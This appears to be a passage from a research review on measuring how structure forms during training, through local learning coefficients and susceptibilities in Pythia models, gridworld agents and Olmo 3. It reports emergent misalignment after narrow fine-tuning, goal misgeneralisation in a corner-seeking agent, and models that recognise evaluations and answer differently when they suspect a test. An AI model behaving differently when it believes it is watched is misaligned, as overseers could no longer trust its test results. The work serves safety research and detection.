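If tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar response vectors, they should form clusters. Gordon and colleagues looked for these clusters in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens with their contexts from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all. After removing the uniform axis that dominates the vectors, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched the resulting network for groups with low conductance, meaning that only a small share of a group's links lead out of it. The search started from one token at a time and removed each group it found before continuing.

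It found 510 clusters. Those the researchers describe contain from a few dozen to several thousand tokens. Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk for multiplication and one for emphasis fall into different clusters, as do "00" in a time of day and "00" in a hexadecimal number. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters that stand for variables after a multiplication sign. Some clusters cover successive parts of a structure. For example, one contains the bracket that opens an HTML tag, others contain the tag's name and attributes, and others contain the parts of the closing tag, which depend on what came earlier.

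A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They judged that, in most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens. This judgement reflects whether the tokens look alike to people, and a cluster can't be given a useful name until someone recognises its theme.

As an independent check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and had low activity on the tokens of randomly chosen other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14M model, which could have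 changed the rate. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading much into the figure, since several features can be active on one token but each token belongs to at most one cluster. The matches suggest that the responses reflect regularities the network represents, but it is unclear whether the unmatched clusters are new structure or artefacts of the clustering.

They also measured the 14M model's clusters using the response vectors of other Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A random set of tokens has a conductance of about 1. The clusters had clearly lower values in every model, so tokens that cluster together in the small model tend to stay together in the larger ones. A new search in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although one would expect larger models to have learned more patterns. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: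 sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier in longer vectors, and a model that responds to more patterns may spread them out. Ji and colleagues also caution that, for Pythia-1B, localization strong enough to preserve the model's predictions made the standard sampler reflect only the prior.

Gordon and colleagues studied the clusters only in finished models, so their results do not show that a new cluster appears when a model learns a new pattern. The embryology maps make this plausible for a few large groups in a much smaller network.

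### Changing the data to change the structure

A correlation between data patterns and heads could reflect something other than the structure that the data produce. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, test the link by intervention. If the matrix χ gives the change in a set of observables μ for a small change h in the data, then

dμ = χ · dh

and one can solve for the data change that should produce a desired change in structure:

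dh = χ⁺ · dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data. When the target lies along one axis of the matrix, this change raises or lowers the weight of the tokens far out on that axis.

Wang and Murfet applied this to the induction axis of the two-layer language model. They measured response vectors for about 4,000 steps' worth of training text, then retrained networks on repeated passes through that text for up to about 20,000 steps. They multiplied the loss on tokens far out on the induction side of the axis by zero, one, two or four, with a gradual transition to normal weight for the other tokens. They trained four networks with each multiplier.

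With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and responses to induction tokens were about a tenth as large as in ordinary networks. With double and quadruple weight, the heads formed earlier and became stronger. Ordinary networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weight often had three. The suppression is unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to predict repeated sequences when doing so does not reduce its loss. It is more informative that the weights came from the response vectors, not from a rule for finding repeated sequences. Wang and Murfet did not report how well such a rule would have worked.

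The intervention had side effects. In the networks without induction heads, responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat, and loss on ordinary text was the highest of the four conditions. Networks with extra weight on induction tokens also had a higher loss than ordinary networks.

Two further interventions tested, without using the equation, whether the spacing fin depends on the data. When Wang and Murfet replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space, the fin did not form as before, and its tokens were spread across another part of the map. When they turned half of all closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, the retrained network developed a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. Its loss on ordinary text was nearly identical to the original's. The maps therefore respond predictably to changes in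 the data, even though they are only two-dimensional pictures of a larger space.

A harder test was to choose between two algorithms for judging whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a network could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since a counting network accepts them all. Both rules have zero training loss, so by the free energy formula the network should learn the one with the lower LLC.

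Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. The examples hardest for nesting networks were nearly valid strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end. The examples that stood out for counting networks were strings whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two and whose running count was mostly below zero, meaning more parentheses had closed than opened so far. They generated many more strings of each kind to make two modified datasets. The chosen kind made up about 18 per cent of one and over a third of the other. They then trained 100 networks on each of the three datasets, the original and the two modified ones.

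| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More nearly nested strings | higher for nesting | higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| More nearly equal strings | higher for counting | lower for both, most of all for nesting | 0.497 |

Adding nearly nested strings eliminated the nesting rule, as predicted, and all 100 networks counted instead. Adding nearly equal strings made nesting more common, also as predicted, but it did so by making nesting simpler, not by making counting more complex as expected. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear formula may break down because the change in the data was not small. The predicted direction was right in both cases, which supports the method as a way to steer training. But the formula got the mechanism wrong in one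 of them, so anyone using it to prevent a dangerous structure would have to check the result.

Hitchcock and colleagues confirmed a similar prediction on their grids of occupied sites. They isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from sites that, given what the model has already seen, must be occupied for a path to reach the top. This part was positive at every density and larger for sparse grids, which suggested that a model would learn about paths more easily from sparse grids. Networks retrained on a higher share of sparse grids learned to produce connected paths faster, and those retrained on a higher share of dense grids learned more slowly. This result is useful independent support because it comes largely from outside Timaeus and uses a different kind of data.

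For alignment, Wang and Murfet propose setting constraints, such as requiring that no component respond to deception patterns in the data, and then solving for training data that enforce them. They describe these uses as prospective. Applying the formula would first require examples of the deception patterns, as would a detector that measures the response to them.

### The reach of the method so far

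Following responses through a long run is expensive. Baker and colleagues report computing the susceptibilities of all 384 heads at a single checkpoint for about $2,000 in Pythia-410M and $5,000 in Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, a curve with 50 checkpoints in the larger model would cost about $250,000. In the patterning experiment on the small language model, computing the responses took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components. They also suggest training an auxiliary model to predict the responses. The researchers also know little about how the sampler's settings affect the estimates.

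The patterns found so far mostly concern the form of text. The 510 clusters include months and seasons, closing quotation marks, mathematical exponents and the words "thus" and "therefore". In each of these cases, a person can see why the token follows from a short stretch of text before it. The hand-defined categories in the smaller model are simpler still. Some clusters depend on longer contexts, such as those for HTML tags, but none of those described concerns what a text implies about the writer, the reader or the model itself. A pattern also has to be common enough in the data to affect the network's weights. To track situational awareness with this method, researchers would first need texts in which predicting the next token correctly requires information about the model's own circumstances.

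## Detecting goal-directed structure

The patterns that susceptibilities have picked out in language models don't show what outcome, if any, a model steers toward. Reinforcement learning is a simpler setting for studying this. A network, called the agent, chooses actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers can design the environment so that pursuing any of several goals earns the same reward, then check which goal the agent has learned.

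*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and tests it on an agent that looks for cheese in a small grid. For part of its training, the agent heads for one corner wherever the cheese is, so the experiment can test whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) changes when the agent's apparent goal changes.

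### Replacing loss with regret

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. One episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If R(w) is the average return with weights w, and R_max is the highest average return that any weights achieve, the regret is

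G(w) = R_max − R(w)

An optimal policy has zero regret, so regret can replace loss. This approach uses a principle from control theory, that a behaviour's probability should fall exponentially with its cost. After n trajectories, the posterior probability of parameters w is proportional to their prior probability times exp(−n·Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is the regret estimated from those trajectories.

A text corpus stays the same whatever a language model predicts, but an agent's trajectories depend on the policy that produced them, and many come from earlier versions of the agent. The researchers therefore weight each trajectory by how much likelier it is under w than under the policy that produced it:

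Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [ q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ) ] · g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under weights w, and wᵢ are the weights that produced τᵢ. The last factor, g(τ), is the best expected return from the trajectory's starting state minus the return the trajectory earned. If an old policy took each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate policy would take each with probability 0.9, the trajectory's weight is 0.81 / 0.25, or 3.24. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so they don't need to be known.

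With these replacements the free energy formula keeps its form, and the LLC measures how tightly good performance constrains a policy's weights. The theory predicts that learning moves from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones.

The proof's main condition is that no reachable trajectory earns more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. Environments without chance satisfy it if the network can represent an optimal policy. A lottery violates it, because if an action yields 10 or nothing with equal probability, the best expected return is 5 and half of the trajectories exceed it. The condition ensures that regret is never negative. Since the average regret of an optimal policy is zero, each of its trajectories must have exactly zero regret, so the estimate Gₙ has no sampling noise there. The theorem doesn't cover agents that trade in markets or negotiate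 with people, because chance can raise their returns above the optimal expected return. The researchers list this among their open problems.

For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition, roughly that the sampling noise in the difference between two nearby policies shrinks along with the difference in their regret. Optimal policies satisfy this condition automatically, but it has to be checked for any other policy. The unwanted policies that a safety monitor should catch during training are often only locally optimal. The theorem also assumes that action probabilities vary analytically (very smoothly) with the weights. The network in the experiment uses ReLU units, which have a kink, so the experiment tests the theory's qualitative picture but not the theorem itself.

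### From the corner to the cheese

The environment is a 13 by 13 grid with walls around the edge, leaving 11 by 11 open cells. The agent controls a mouse in one cell, and a piece of cheese sits in another. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, multiplied by a discount rate for every step after the first. The rate was 0.98 in the main experiment, so a ten-step path earned about 0.83. In that experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of training levels and could be anywhere in the other 60 per cent. Because there are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, the researchers could compute the regret exactly.

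The agent is a convolutional network (the standard kind for images) with 15 convolutional layers. It went through three phases during training, with long plateaus in regret between rapid drops.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, whatever the situation | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
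| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimates come from 25 training runs with different random seeds. The researchers assigned checkpoints to phases by comparing the agent's action probabilities in all the arrangements with the ideal version of each policy. The LLC rose rapidly at each transition while the regret fell, a pattern they call opposing staircases.

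The LLC was not simply regret on another scale. In the 23 runs with all three phases, it rose by different amounts per unit of regret at the two transitions, and chance would be unlikely to produce so large a difference (p ≈ 0.0001). The overall size of the weights did not explain the LLC curve either, because the weights grew steadily throughout.

In every run, the LLC gradually fell during phase 3, although the policy and the regret barely changed. The researchers attribute this to SGD settling on simpler representations of the same policy. A monitor that flagged every change in the LLC as a possible change of goal would raise a false alarm during this phase.

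The phases depend on the training set-up. An agent that trains only on corner levels learns to go to the corner and continues to do so when the cheese is elsewhere. An agent that trains only on random levels has no reason to favour the corner and skips the phases in which other agents do. With a discount rate of 0.99 and 60 or 70 per cent random levels, agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With a rate of 0.98 and 70 per cent random levels, only some did.

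When phase 2 occurred, a simple formula based on the discount rate and the share of random levels predicted its start to within 9.1 per cent. With 60 per cent random levels, the formula predicts a start at about 740 gradient steps for a discount rate of 0.97 and about 990 for 0.98. A lower rate penalises long paths more heavily, and phase 1 produces long paths because the mouse wastes half its moves once it reaches a wall.

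Estimating the LLC took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, compared with three hours for a whole training run. The sampler also moved the weights far from the checkpoint. The researchers set nβ to 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies had an average regret about 0.33 higher than the checkpoint's. In this grid the best possible average return is about 0.86, and an ideal phase 2 policy has a regret of about 0.37, so the typical sampled version of a cheese-seeking agent did almost as badly as an agent that heads for the corner. Unlike a language model's loss, regret has an upper limit, so if the sampler moves too far, every sampled agent performs like a generic bad one and the estimate becomes uninformative. The researchers tuned their settings to avoid this.

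### A run that stops in the middle

In one run, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 gradient steps. The researchers point out that stopping the run there would have produced a "misaligned" agent, since the designer might well have wanted one that seeks the cheese. In their account, such an agent can arise without a flaw in the optimiser, because below the critical sample size the posterior gives more weight to the simpler policy despite its higher regret.

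They apply the same reasoning to language models. A reward model, which learns to score answers from human preferences, may learn that longer answers are better because that rule is simpler than a full account of quality. An agent trained in many environments may learn to acquire resources in all of them because that is simpler than representing a separate strategy for each. They base these arguments on the theory and did not test them in the gridworld.

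The numbers from the gridworld do not support this explanation for the timing. The LLC estimates for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 202, and the regrets of the ideal policies differ by about 0.37. By the formula for the critical sample size, the posterior would start to favor the cheese-seeking policy at about 4,600 trajectories. Each gradient step used 9,600 environments in parallel, so training passed that number in the first step, but the agent was still seeking the corner 2,000 steps later. Gradient descent moving slowly from one policy to the other would explain the timing equally well. The researchers claim only qualitative predictions.

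A developer would also have noticed a problem with the agent in phase 2. On about 71 per cent of the random levels, the cheese is not on any shortest path to the corner, so the agent misses it and its average reward is low. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent performs competently outside its training data but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend, is more dangerous because the agent can get full reward in training.

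### When reward cannot separate the goals

If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that seeks the corner and an agent that seeks the cheese both have zero regret. The experimenters learned which goal the gridworld agent had by watching it on levels where the cheese was elsewhere. A useful detector would have to distinguish the two goals without such levels.

In a partial test described in an appendix to the study, the researchers took agents from runs with mixed levels and estimated the LLC again using only corner levels, where phases 2 and 3 earn the same reward. The transition between the two phases often still appeared as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. This can happen because a cheese-seeking agent may rely on weights that locate the cheese even when it is in the corner. Disturbing those weights lowers its reward but not that of an agent that always heads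 for the corner.

This is the study's most encouraging result for detection, because the geometry of the regret changed on data where the regret itself could not. But the estimates varied much more, within a run and between seeds, than estimates on the training mixture. The researchers could interpret the spike only because they already knew from the agent's behaviour when the transition had happened. The agents had also trained on random levels, which taught them to seek the cheese. An agent trained only on corner levels would probably make no such transition, so its developers would have a curve with a final plateau and nothing to compare it with.

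Refined LLCs could show which part of the network had changed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* suggests estimating them for individual layers of an agent. Estimating them on different data is harder. On levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, a corner-seeking agent is far from a minimum of the regret, so the estimate could be negative.

More fundamentally, no version of the LLC shows which goal an agent has learned, because many different goals can constrain the weights equally tightly. Suppose a second agent trains in a mirror-image grid and learns to seek the bottom-right corner. Reflecting the grid and the network's filters turns one learning problem into the other, so the two agents should have almost the same LLC even though they go to opposite corners.

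### Responses to starting positions

Susceptibilities carry more information because they link components to particular situations. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the same gridworld. The method slightly raises the probability of one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese, rather than that of a token in its context. It then estimates how the regret attributable to one component would respond, using the same kind of covariance as in language models. The network has six components (three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the output layer), so each starting arrangement gets a vector of six responses.

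When the arrangements were coloured by the direction of the mouse from the cheese, a pattern appeared. During phases 1 and 2, the arrangements with large responses were mainly those where the mouse started to the right of the cheese, below it or both, so that it had to move left or up. The others had responses close to zero and gained clear ones during the transition to phase 3, when the agent began to reach cheese in every direction. Two clusters appeared early in phase 3 and later merged, and the responses became smaller overall.

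The components that responded most also changed. In phase 1, the main axis of variation lay almost entirely in the second fully connected layer. From phase 2 on, it lay mostly in the first two convolutional blocks, which process the picture of the grid. This makes sense because the phase 1 policy ignores the picture.

A researcher who saw only these responses could guess that the agent in phase 2 had specialised in moving up and left, which is closer to identifying a goal than anything the LLC provides. However, the guess depends on sorting the arrangements by direction, which the researchers chose to do because they understood the task. In a language model, the equivalent would be a set of situations sorted by how each possible goal would apply to them.

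Elliott and colleagues checked the responses in two independent ways. First, they altered the network's internal activations to make the agent move differently, and found that it was harder on average to steer the agent away from the directions the susceptibilities singled out. Second, they sampled nearby weights and found that those directions had the lowest regret. Changing the training levels changed which directions these were.

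They also report two findings that could not be seen from the policy alone. The network's internal organisation kept simplifying in phase 3 while its behaviour was nearly fixed. The responses at the end of training also still reflected when the agent had made its transitions, which differed between agents that passed through the corner-seeking phase and those that skipped it. If this also holds in larger models, researchers might use Elliott and colleagues' method to learn something about a finished model's history without the intermediate checkpoints.

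The definition also covers the hard case, because it lets researchers raise the probability of an arrangement that never occurred in training. For example, two agents might both get perfect reward on corner levels, with one seeking the cheese and the other the corner, and then face a new level with the cheese at the bottom right. Suppose the sampler draws three settings of one component, with regrets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on corner levels.

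| Agent | Regret on the new level, three samples | Minus regret on corner levels | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Seeks the corner | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | +0.007 |

In this invented example, the susceptibility separates the two goals, but running the agents on the new level would too, since the first has zero regret there and the second has 0.8. The susceptibility adds information about which component is responsible. It would be more useful for an agent that behaved well on test levels and differently elsewhere, but the gridworld agents cannot recognise a test.

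### Finding the goal from behaviour

Identifying an agent's goal can take many tests, even in small environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

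The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were correct for 89.7 per cent of those pairs. Agents valued colours and shapes separately and to different degrees, with shape usually mattering more, so the scores did not correspond to a single goal such as "red cross".

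After the second stage of training, agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when it was irrelevant to the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce different preferences. These results support one premise of the concern about deceptive alignment, that a goal learned early can survive later training, but only for small maze agents.

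Brown and Young also predicted preferences from the training history alone, without examining any network's weights. They simulated how a handful of hidden values would change to earn more reward. A method that measures the loss landscape would have to detect something that such behavioural models and tests miss, or detect it earlier, to justify the much greater computation it requires.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

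In language models, the closest parallel is emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured this in three versions of a model, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside those topics, with eight answers to each, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned, respectively.

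A set of risky financial answers is ambiguous in the same way as the corner levels, because a model that gives bad advice only about money can fit it as well as a model that is harmful in general. The theory predicts that training would favour whichever model has the lower LLC, which researchers could test by estimating the LLC of both.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, tried to find when broad misalignment appears. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner's team froze the original model and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to its weights that is the product of two vectors. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, which they located by tracking the direction in which the adapter moved.

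The test compares the adapter's position at a given training step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. It computes the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the current position to the other two. On a straight path, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. A sudden rise in the cosine therefore indicates that training has changed direction.

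Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly released model, and a dataset of risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment and saw a spike in the cosine at about step 200, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. They then trained the model on safe advice and on risky advice again, and the cosine oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradients was not a reliable signal either.

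They also traced one striking result to a flaw in the data. About 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model and keep it aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after they matched the lengths, training on bad advice could misalign the model again.

This is a serious but not decisive challenge to the idea of a reliable transition. Rao and colleagues compare a spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a larger adapter. They also tested behaviour only at every 25th step, using 400 answers to eight questions, and counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below a cut-off. Such coarse sampling could blur a brief transition, and a cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden.

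Rao and colleagues did not estimate an LLC, and the two gridworld studies leave the training of language models to future work. It therefore appears to be an open question whether the LLC changes when emergent misalignment begins. The rank-1 adapter would be a good place to start, because researchers could estimate a refined LLC for its two vectors with the rest of the model frozen. The adapter has some degeneracy by construction, because doubling one vector and halving the other leaves the model unchanged.

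The cosine changes whenever the adapter turns towards a new direction, but an adapter could turn from a harmless direction to a harmful one without any lasting change in its LLC.

Researchers would also need a measure of misalignment that does not depend on a cut-off. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* provides one such measure, which uses fixed pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and tracks how much fine-tuning shifts the model's preference towards the misaligned one. In the main set of 50 pairs, preference shifted towards the misaligned answer for all 50 in the medical and finance versions and for 49 in the sports version. The answers all came from the medical version, so they may represent its kind of misalignment best. Researchers could compute this score at every checkpoint and compare it with the LLC curve. They could also use the misaligned answers as the change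 in data for a susceptibility, to see when the adapter begins to respond to them.

Such an experiment would need a control, since any fine-tuning may change the LLC. Rao and colleagues' length-matched pairs of safe and risky financial advice could provide one. If the same change in the LLC also appeared during training on the safe advice, it would not be a sign of misalignment.

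## Detecting situational awareness

Researchers have already measured situational awareness at several points in a language model's training, either by training classifiers on internal activations or by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test. Nearly all of these measurements concern evaluation awareness. If a detector based on the LLC or susceptibilities showed awareness appearing at a different point in training, someone would have to explain the difference.

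Most of the evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the developers published checkpoints saved during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the base model first learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then longer documents. Three further phases turn it into a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earns a reward when a check confirms its answer.

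### A distinction already present in the base model

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six openly released models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and four checkpoints each of the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether the wording suggests a real user or an evaluator. For each layer, they subtracted the model's activations on the evaluator version from those on the user version and averaged the differences. The average is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's probe score is its position along that direction.

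They then computed probe scores for 100 real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to state something it does not believe. In the best layer of every model, the probability that a randomly chosen real conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen MASK prompt exceeded 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a useless probe. Choosing the best layer inflates this result, but random directions stayed near 0.5 in every layer.

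The probe already worked in the base versions of Olmo 3, improved markedly after SFT, and then stayed about as good. Its direction also changed little after SFT. The cosine similarity between the directions at any two of the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints was at least 0.998, an angle of less than four degrees. The similarity between these checkpoints' directions and the base model's was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees.

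The largest internal change in these results came during SFT, but the distinction could have first formed at any time in pretraining, because Heidari and colleagues tested only the finished base model. Larger models seem to draw the distinction more clearly. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found that probe-measured awareness increased with model size across four families. They compared finished models, so their result doesn't show whether the ability grows smoothly within one training run.

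It is also unclear how much of the probe's success comes from detecting awareness. The 16 pairs match in style and topic, but the MASK prompts and the real conversations differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may be partly detecting those differences. In one of the six models, the direction that separated tests from real use reversed between benchmarks when the researchers averaged over all tokens. Within the MASK prompts, the probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than for a random direction. But pushing the activations towards the evaluator end made some models mention tests more often, so the direction has some influence on their output.

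### How often models mention a test

Verbalised evaluation awareness means that a model's written reasoning refers to being tested. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts, from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it believes it is being evaluated). *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) used eight outputs for each of 444 harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, and counted any output in which a judge model found a passage about being under evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used two other sets of harmful requests and counted only passages that the judge classed as referring to a test.

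| Study | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues, 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Heidari and colleagues, 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Bharadwaj and Kirk, 32B | about 1.2% | much higher | sharply lower | higher again |
| Feng and colleagues, 32B | not measured | low | similar to SFT | much higher |

All the studies find more verbalised awareness at the end of training than at their earliest checkpoint, but they disagree about what happens in between. Bharadwaj and Kirk found a sharp fall after DPO. Feng and colleagues did not, and neither did Heidari and colleagues in the 32B model. Different prompts and counting rules could explain the disagreement. The judge model probably doesn't, since Feng's group and Bharadwaj and Kirk both used GPT-5-mini. A reader found a note in Bharadwaj and Kirk's files saying that different judges had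 scored different phases, but the two replied under their post that the note was out of date.

The training data offer a simple explanation for the rise during SFT. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the SFT and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in the SFT data, and 21 per cent of them mentioned a test. The model may therefore have learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's remarks that a prompt might be a test, which it could do without knowing anything about its own circumstances.

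In the DPO data, 8 per cent of the preferred answers and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones mentioned a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggested that verbalised awareness fell because 8 per cent is still less than 21 per cent. A commenter objected that DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers. In the simplest case, where a single probability sets how often the model mentions a test, DPO raises that probability whenever preferred answers mention tests more often than rejected ones. By this argument, the rate should have risen. The fall remains unexplained, and one published DPO checkpoint is not enough to show whether it was gradual.

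The increase during RLVR has better support. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, compared Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of RLVR. Olmo 3.1 mentioned tests nearly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk then measured ten checkpoints within this phase. The rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average over five benchmarks, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, whose more realistic prompts had the lowest rate. The rate fluctuated during training, at roughly the same steps in all five benchmarks.

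Other developers have also seen awareness rise during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an increase from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one reinforcement-learning run. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, cited in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, verbalised awareness rose over training to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the training procedure was different. The percentages are not comparable with those for Olmo 3, because the prompts and criteria differ.

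Most of what the judges counted is weak evidence. In the 32B model, nearly all of the rise that Heidari and colleagues measured comes from outputs rated 1, "weak or ambiguous", such as a remark that the user might be checking for consistency. Outputs rated 2 or 3 were most common in the base model, at about 16 in 3,000, compared with 2 after SFT and 4 at the end. A second judge, which rated the same outputs from 0 to 100 without detailed criteria, gave a positive score to 15 per cent of the base model's outputs, 64 per cent after SFT and 60 per cent at the end, which would place the entire rise in SFT. But of 80 outputs that this judge rated highly and the first, stricter judge scored 0, only 4 explicitly mentioned evaluation. The rest mostly discussed the instructions or the role the prompt assigned.

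The measures also mix different kinds of suspicion. When a model writes that a user may be probing its boundaries, it could be reacting to a jailbreak attempt, which also happens in real use. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning about a test of ability from reasoning about a test of boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it framed the prompt as a test of ability.

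### Internal change and spoken change

The probe results suggest that little changes after SFT, but verbalised awareness keeps changing. Both can be true if the later phases mainly alter how readily the model writes about tests. Feng and colleagues also found evidence of internal change during RLVR. They compared each neuron's activation in sentences that mention a test with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. From SFT to the final checkpoint, more neurons had average activations that differed by over one standard deviation, and the typical difference among the most selective neurons grew.

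Heidari and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, while Feng and colleagues read them during the reasoning. The model's ability to recognize a test prompt might have been nearly fixed by the time of the later change, which might concern how it writes sentences about tests. This matters for a method based on the loss landscape, because a change in a component's refined LLC (the coefficient for its weights alone, on chosen data) could reflect a change in either recognition or writing.

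To be fully situationally aware, a model must also act on what it knows. Aranguri and Bloom found that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in outputs that mentioned a test. Some of that gap arises because a model tends to refuse the same prompts that make it suspicious. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared outputs that did and did not mention a test in response to the same question. A modest gap remained, and it seemed to grow during RLVR, though it varied a lot between checkpoints.

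### Why plateaus are a poor guide here

The evidence so far suggests that evaluation awareness builds up over several training phases, each with its own objective. Looking for plateaus in one LLC curve is poorly suited to this, because the LLC is defined for a particular loss on particular data, and both change when training moves from web text to example answers, then to preferences and then to rewards. The curve could jump at each switch for that reason alone. Developers choose when to switch, so they would learn nothing new from a boundary there.

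They could keep one dataset and one loss for the whole run. A model later trained on another objective may then be far from a minimum of the old loss, which can make the estimate negative. Within a phase, the changes have no obvious plateau either. In SFT, verbalised awareness declined mildly after its initial rise. In RLVR, it climbed unevenly over about 2,300 steps. Even at the end, it appeared in a small share of outputs on prompts unusually likely to provoke it, and the model was learning much else at the same time.

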